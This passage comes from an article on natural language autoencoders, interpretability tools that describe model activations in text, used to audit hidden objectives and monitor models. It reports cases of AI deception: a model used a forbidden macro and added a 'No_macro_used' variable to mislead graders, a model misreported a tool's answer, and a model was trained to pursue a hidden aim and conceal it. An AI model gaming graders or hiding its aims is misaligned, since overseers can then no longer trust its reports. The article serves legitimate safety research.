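This is stronger evidence than the steered rhyme, because the edit did not contain the answer. It changed only whether even numbers brought a reward or a penalty, and the model's choice changed accordingly. The result also suggests that "reward" and "penalty" have their ordinary meanings in the NLA's text, at least here. If their meanings were swapped, the edit should have pushed the model further towards even numbers. However, small changes to the prompt or the reward's size alter how often the model answers with even numbers, and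 the result does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Intentions are even harder to read. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model never wrote that this was its aim. The description may well be right, but anyone who sees that variable above a script full of macros will suspect a trick, so an NLA that had recovered the code from the vector could produce the same description.

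The position of a description can help show whether a model planned an act, because a description of the plan should appear before the act. In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. However, the absence of an earlier description is only weak evidence that there was no plan.

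### The audit of a hidden aim

The most demanding test was an audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden objective. The model had learned to act on 47 of the 52 reward-model biases in the fictional Oxford study and to conceal this. An investigator can find many of the resulting habits just by talking to the model, but it is harder to work out what they have in common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and, depending on the trial, could also use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder with its dictionary of learned features, or search the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder at the same layer, on general text that did not mention the Oxford study. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a recognised phenomenon.

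Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a case of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for chocolate in recipes and for other single biases, but none for reward-model bias in general. The NLA helped agents name the abstract idea that connected the model's habits, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found.

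The sparse autoencoder's failure also doesn't show that abstract ideas are hard to read, because the general idea was missing from its feature dictionary, much as "black hole" is missing from a lens's vocabulary. A dictionary contains only the features worth learning from its training text, and general text rarely discusses the biases of reward models. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fictional study.

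It is less certain that the NLA found the idea in the vector. Its reader began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information about the Oxford study. Given a vector that encodes only chocolate in a recipe, the reader might add "reward model bias" from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this implicit knowledge and think that NLA training drew it out. This addition would be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it would not accurately describe the vector.

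Descriptions from the later layer's readers mentioned only individual biases. This counts against the explanation if those readers also started as copies of the misaligned model, because they could have added the general idea from memory just as easily. Running the same reader on vectors from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it processes a recipe with chocolate would test the explanation directly. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, the idea would have to come from the reader.

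Another approach is to remove what the two models share. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's vectors from those of the fine-tuned one and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word in most cases when models had been trained to conceal one, and further training on such differences improved the results for models not used in that training. For the hidden aim, subtraction should cancel much of the content about recipes, but how well this would work is uncertain because such an aim is less likely than a secret word to add the same thing to every vector.

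The win rates are also low, with at least 85% of these audits failing. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional study, a simple search for "reward model" usually found it at once, and the NLA did not help. NLAs are most useful when the cause of a behaviour is not in any text the auditor can search.

### Use in monitoring

Anthropic now relies on such tools, within limits. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team is concentrating on misaligned reasoning that models do not put into words and on the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor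 than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic already uses methods that turn vectors into text to help monitor deployed models, but does not yet trust them as the main defence. This limited use seems about right given the evidence. If a measure moves in the right direction, a safety team can use it to judge which of two tests looks more artificial to a model, or to choose which transcripts a person should read first. But a transcript isn't necessarily safe just because no description mentioned a bad intention.
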